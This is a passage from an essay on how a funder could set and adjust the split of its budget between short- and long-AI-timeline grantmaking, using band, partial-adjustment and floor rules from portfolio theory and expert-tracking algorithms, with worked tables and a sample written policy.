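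*Capital Market Equilibrium with Transaction Costs* (Constantinides 2005, first published in 1986) gives the underlying reason. Small deviations from the best proportions barely affect an investor's welfare, so investors cope with large trading costs by trading much less often and in smaller amounts. The investor in this paper has no forecasts to respond to, though, and trades only to restore a mix that market movements have disturbed. *A Primer on Portfolio Choice with Small Transaction Costs* (Muhle-Karbe, Reppen and Soner 2016) covers an investor whose expected returns keep changing. That investor also does best with a wide band and little trading, but trading costs do much more harm, because the investor misses opportunities while waiting. A funder that follows AI forecasts is like this second investor, so it should accept a wide band but not assume that waiting does little harm.

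A short deadline leaves less time to recover the cost of a move, so small gaps are less worth closing. With one useful year left instead of three, the threshold in the first formula rises from 8 points to almost 14. But when a gap is large enough to be worth closing, a year's delay gives up a larger share of the gain. Holding 20% against a target of 50% loses 20 million dollars' worth of good a year. If the funder has ten useful years left, moving now for 5 million gains 195 million, and waiting a year gives up about a tenth of that. With three years left, moving now gains 55 million, and waiting a year gives up more than a third.

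Waiting to move the shares is even worse if grants take time to work. If three years remain and a research project needs two and a half, the funder has six months to start it. A funder with short timelines should therefore tolerate small gaps between its current and target shares but close large ones quickly.

### How far to move

Once a share is outside the band, how far to move it depends on how the cost is charged. If the funder pays a fixed amount per move, it should go all the way to the target, because stopping early saves nothing and means paying again sooner. If it pays in proportion to the money it moves, it should stop at the near edge of the band. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues explain that an investor with proportional costs trades only as much as needed to keep the portfolio inside the band. With a target of 50% and a band of 12 points on either side, a funder with proportional costs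 would move a share from 20% to 38%.

If the cost grows with the square of the move, the funder shouldn't use a band. *Dynamic Trading with Predictable Returns and Transaction Costs* (Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen, 2013) solves this case for an investor and finds that the best policy always closes the same fraction of the gap, whatever its size. The fraction is smaller when trading costs more and larger when deviations do more harm. In a test on commodity futures, the policy's return per unit of risk, after costs, was about 20% better than that of the best policy that looked only one period ahead.

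The best fraction for the funder follows from two numbers. Let L be the yearly loss from a 10-point gap and C the cost of a 10-point move. If the target is equally likely to rise or fall by the same amount, the best fraction k satisfies

C·k² = L·(1 − k)

At a credence of 40%, L is about 2.1% of the budget. If C is 5%, k is 47%, so closing half the gap each year is close to ideal. If C is 2%, the funder should close a little over 60% of the gap each year.

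Gârleanu and Heje Pedersen also advise investors to aim for a weighted average of today's best portfolio and the ones they expect to want later, so a signal that will last gets more weight than one that will soon fade. This mostly makes no difference for a funder, because a well-formed credence already equals its expected future value. The exception is the rise in a ten-year credence that comes only from time passing. If the funder expects this rise to add 2 points a year to its target, and gives half the weight to today's target and half to next year's aim, it should aim 2 points above today's target.

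A foundation faces all three kinds of cost. The review and the announcement cost about the same whatever the size of the change. Ending programmes costs more when the foundation withdraws more money from them, and hiring gets disproportionately harder as it speeds up. The foundation can use a band to decide whether to move the shares and a yearly limit to control how fast they move.

### The rules on one series

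Suppose, as an invented example, that the funder's credence over eight years is 20, 25, 40, 50, 45, 35, 45 and 50%. Suppose also, for now, that each number is the right credence at the time and that the stakes are equal, so the target share equals the credence. The funder's share starts at 20%, and the funder moves it immediately after each reading if its rule requires it.

The trigger rule in the table sets the share to 40% when the credence reaches 40%, and back to 20% if the credence falls to 25%. In the two noisy columns, each reading after the first is equally likely to be 10 points too high or 10 points too low, and the results are averages over all possible combinations of errors. Losses are yearly averages as a percentage of the budget and exclude the cost of moving.

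| Rule | Loss, accurate readings | Points moved | Loss, noisy readings | Points moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20% | 11% | 0 | 11% | 0 |
| Calendar review every second year, from year 1 | 0.7% | 25 | 2.2% | 43 |
| Trigger at 40% | 0.8% | 20 | 2.2% | 40 |
| Band, move at a gap of 10 points | 0.2% | 55 | 1.8% | 85 |
| Band, move at a gap of 12 points | 0.8% | 20 | 1.9% | 69 |
| Half adjustment every year | 0.6% | 34 | 1.2% | 45 |
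| Full tracking | 0% | 60 | 1.9% | 98 |

Every rule that moves the shares at all avoids most of the loss from keeping them fixed. With accurate readings, the losses under these six rules differ by less than 1% of the budget a year, which is smaller than the uncertainty in almost any input. The rules differ much more in how much money they move.

Some of those differences are luck. The two bands have nearly the same threshold, but the 10-point band moves 55 points in total and the 12-point band only 20, because several gaps in this series are exactly 10 points. The calendar rule depends just as much on its starting date. If the funder reviewed in even years instead of odd ones, it would move 60 points instead of 25 and lose 1.0% a year instead of 0.7%. The trigger did well because 40% happened to be a good threshold for this series. A trigger at 55% would never have fired, and the funder would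 have lost as much as with a fixed share.

Noisy readings change the ranking of the rules. Full tracking copies every error into the budget, so it moves almost 100 points and still loses as much as the 12-point band. Half adjustment does best because it averages each reading with the ones before it. But a funder that has already smoothed its credence to reduce noise shouldn't also use half adjustment for that purpose. If it smoothed its credence by half each year and also waited for a 12-point gap, it would not move until the fourth year of the series, and it would lose 2.0% a year even with accurate readings.

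The next table adds the cost of moving and shows the total over the eight years with accurate readings, as a percentage of one year's budget. A 10-point move costs 5% in every column, but the columns differ in how much larger and smaller moves cost.

| Rule | Same cost for any move | Cost in proportion to size | Cost grows with the square of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 20% | 86% | 86% | 86% |
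| 10-point band | 22% | 29% | 43% |
| 12-point band | 11% | 16% | 26% |
| Half adjustment | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Full tracking | 35% | 30% | 30% |

Half adjustment is the best of these rules in the last column but the worst of the moving rules in the first, where the funder pays for seven separate changes. The most important thing for a funder to know about its own costs is whether they come mostly from deciding to change or from changing quickly. The fixed share does much worse than the other rules in every column. It would beat the 12-point band only if the band's single 20-point move cost about 80% of a year's budget. If the credence had stayed near 20%, the fixed share would have lost almost nothing.

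### A floor under each bucket

Any rule that follows the evidence can reduce a bucket to almost nothing. If the evidence then reverses, the funder has no staff left in that field and a credence so low that it takes years of news to raise it. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) studies a version of this problem in machine prediction, where several "experts" make forecasts and the best one may change over time. Its solution is called the "fixed share" algorithm because each expert gives up a fixed fraction of its weight to be shared among all of them, although the weights themselves change every round.

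Robinson and Herbster, in *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory*, set out the two steps. First, the algorithm multiplies each expert's weight by a factor that is smaller the worse the expert's latest forecast was, and rescales the weights to add up to one. If it scores forecasts by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the outcome, this step is Bayes' rule. Call the result v. For n experts, the second step sets each new weight to

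w = (1 − α)v + α/n

No weight can then fall below α/n. With two experts and α at 10%, the floor is 5%.

The floor makes a large difference when the evidence changes direction. If the short-timeline view starts at 20% and three results in a row each favour long timelines by a Bayes factor of 4, Bayes' rule alone lowers it to 0.4%. With the algorithm's second step, it falls only to 6.8%. If two results of the same strength then favour short timelines, Bayes' rule alone raises the view to about 6%, while the algorithm raises it to 57%.

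In the first case, Bayes' rule gives the correct answer, 6%, if the funder has the right probabilities for each result and one view is true throughout. The second step is reasonable if the better forecaster may change from time to time, with α as the chance of a change in each period. Whether transformative AI arrives by a given date doesn't change in this way, but one team may well forecast better while progress is fast and the other when it slows. That is one reason for a floor, and another is that the funder's Bayes factors may be badly off.

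The algorithm also comes with a guarantee. Herbster and Warmuth compare it with the best sequence of experts that anyone could have picked in hindsight, divided into k + 1 stretches with one expert for each. The guarantee limits how much worse the algorithm can do, and it holds for any series of outcomes. For T rounds and logarithmic scoring, Robinson and Herbster give the limit on the extra loss as

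(k + 1) ln n + (T − 1)H(k/(T − 1))

where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

For a funder with only a handful of annual budget reviews, this limit is so loose that it is almost useless. With two teams, eight yearly questions and one change of best team, the extra loss could be as high as 4.3, or 0.53 per question. By comparison, someone who answered 50% to every yes-or-no question would lose 0.69 per question. With a hundred questions and one change, the limit falls to 0.07 per question. The limit therefore starts to be useful if the funder scores its teams on many short-range questions.

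The guarantee also requires the funder to score every team after every round, but nobody can score a forecast of transformative AI by 2036 until the AI arrives or the date passes. The guarantee assumes that α equals k/(T − 1), which requires knowing beforehand how often the best team will change. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* proposes a way to tune α automatically, with some additional loss. The guarantee covers only the accuracy of predictions, so it doesn't limit how much good a budget loses or account for the cost of moving money.

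Robinson and Herbster address that last omission. The second step pulls every weight towards equality in every round, which in an investment portfolio means constant trading. With α at 10%, a 30% share would become 32% even if no news had arrived. They favour a version that adjusts the weights only as much as needed to keep each one above its minimum. This is also simpler for the funder, which follows its usual rule and never lets either bucket fall below, say, 10%.

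A 10% floor is 10 million dollars a year, enough to occupy one grantmaker at Coefficient Giving's average grant volume per grantmaker. Holding 10% costs about 1.7% of the budget when the target is 5%, and about 7% when the target is 1%. These costs are high if other donors would sustain the field, but reasonable if this funder's specialist is the only person who knows where the good projects are.

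### A written policy

The funder can combine a band, a yearly limit and a floor in a policy short enough for trustees to remember. The numbers below fit the worked example, and other funders would need to change them.

| Element | Text of the policy |
|---|---|
| Series | Each January, research staff record the probability of transformative AI within ten years. They write down the raw forecasts, any discount for noise and the reason for it. |
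| Deadline | Staff also record the probability of arrival by the end of 2036. They use this second number to tell new evidence from the passage of time. |
| Target | Staff calculate the target share from the ten-year probability, the stakes and what other donors are spending. Trustees do not discount it again. |
| Threshold | If the target and the actual share differ by 12 points or more, the funder starts to move and continues until it reaches the current target. |
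| Early review | Staff take an extra reading if they think the evidence since January amounts to a Bayes factor of 2 or more in either direction. |
| Decider | A researcher who works for neither bucket presents the number. The move begins after 30 days unless a majority of trustees vote against it and publish their reasons internally. |
| Yearly limit | The short-timeline share rises or falls by at most 10 points a year. The funder cuts one bucket only as fast as the other can spend the money well. |
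| Floor | Neither bucket falls below 10% of the budget. |
| Reversal | If the target crosses the current share during a move, the move stops. A move in the other direction needs a new gap of 12 points. The funder honours every grant it has signed. |

If the funder's target rose from 20% to 25%, it would leave the share unchanged. If the target rose to 36%, an increase the size of Lifland's 2022 update, the funder would raise the share to 30% in the first year and 36% in the second. Reaching a target of 50% would take three years. A Bayes factor of 2 is a natural point for an early review because it raises a credence of 20% to 33%, just past the threshold.

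On the eight-year series, with accurate readings, the funder would raise the share to 30% in year 3, 40% in year 4 and 45% in year 5, a total move of 25 points, and then keep it there. It would lose 0.9% of its budget a year. Without the yearly limit it would lose slightly less, but it would have to place an extra 20 million dollars in a single year, which takes two new grantmakers at once.

Making the move the default is the most debatable part. Trustees who oppose a change then have to vote against it and give a reason that somebody can check a year later, whereas if the change needed a vote to pass, they could postpone it by asking for more analysis. The danger is that a bad forecast could lead to a bad budget without anyone taking responsibility for it. The 30 days, the written discount and the yearly limit reduce this risk but don't remove it. A funder that doesn't yet trust its forecasts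 could require a vote for the first two or three years and compare the trustees' decisions with what the default would have done.

The policy allows hiring during a review, so the funder can start looking for a grantmaker when the gap is 8 points and the credence is rising, before it decides to move the share. A search is a small burden compared with a year's delay, and the person hired may be useful even if the share doesn't change.

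### Signs that the policy is failing

The funder should look for patterns in its recorded credences as well as in its shares. If its credence for the fixed deadline rises year after year, it is probably reacting too little each time, since it could have predicted each rise from the one before. Three rises in a row are only weak evidence of this. Even five changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in sixteen if rises and falls were equally likely. The funder should consider the size of the changes as well as their number, since one large rise can balance many small falls. Several moves of the share in one direction are a weaker sign of underreaction, because a yearly limit spreads one large change over several years.

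It is also suspicious if the gap repeatedly comes out at 11 points, just under the threshold. The staff who estimate the target know the threshold, and some of them may prefer not to cross it. The funder can test for this by asking an outsider who doesn't know the current share to estimate the target from the same forecasts.

A review can do more damage than the gap it is meant to close. Managers tend to leave posts empty and put off new programmes until they know their budgets, as Open Philanthropy did with its lead programme in 2023. Staff can count the vacancies and grants waiting for a decision. If the waiting does more damage than the gap does in a year, the funder should decide immediately or announce that the shares will stay the same until a set date.

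Asset prices can also change the shares without anyone deciding to change them. Suppose a funder with a budget of $100 million a year has promised the long-timeline bucket $80 million of it and gives the short-timeline bucket whatever is left. If its investments do well and the budget grows to $150 million, the short-timeline share rises from 20% to 47%. If the budget falls to $85 million, the share drops to 6%, below the floor. A funder whose wealth is in AI companies might see its short-timeline share rise just as forecasts shorten, and mistake this for a good policy. It should ask whether the share would have moved the same way if its money had been in government bonds.

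Finally, the funder should check how often it overrides the rule. One override in ten years may be good judgement, but if trustees override the rule at most reviews, they are allocating by discretion. Staff and grantees are then planning around written thresholds that no longer affect their funding.
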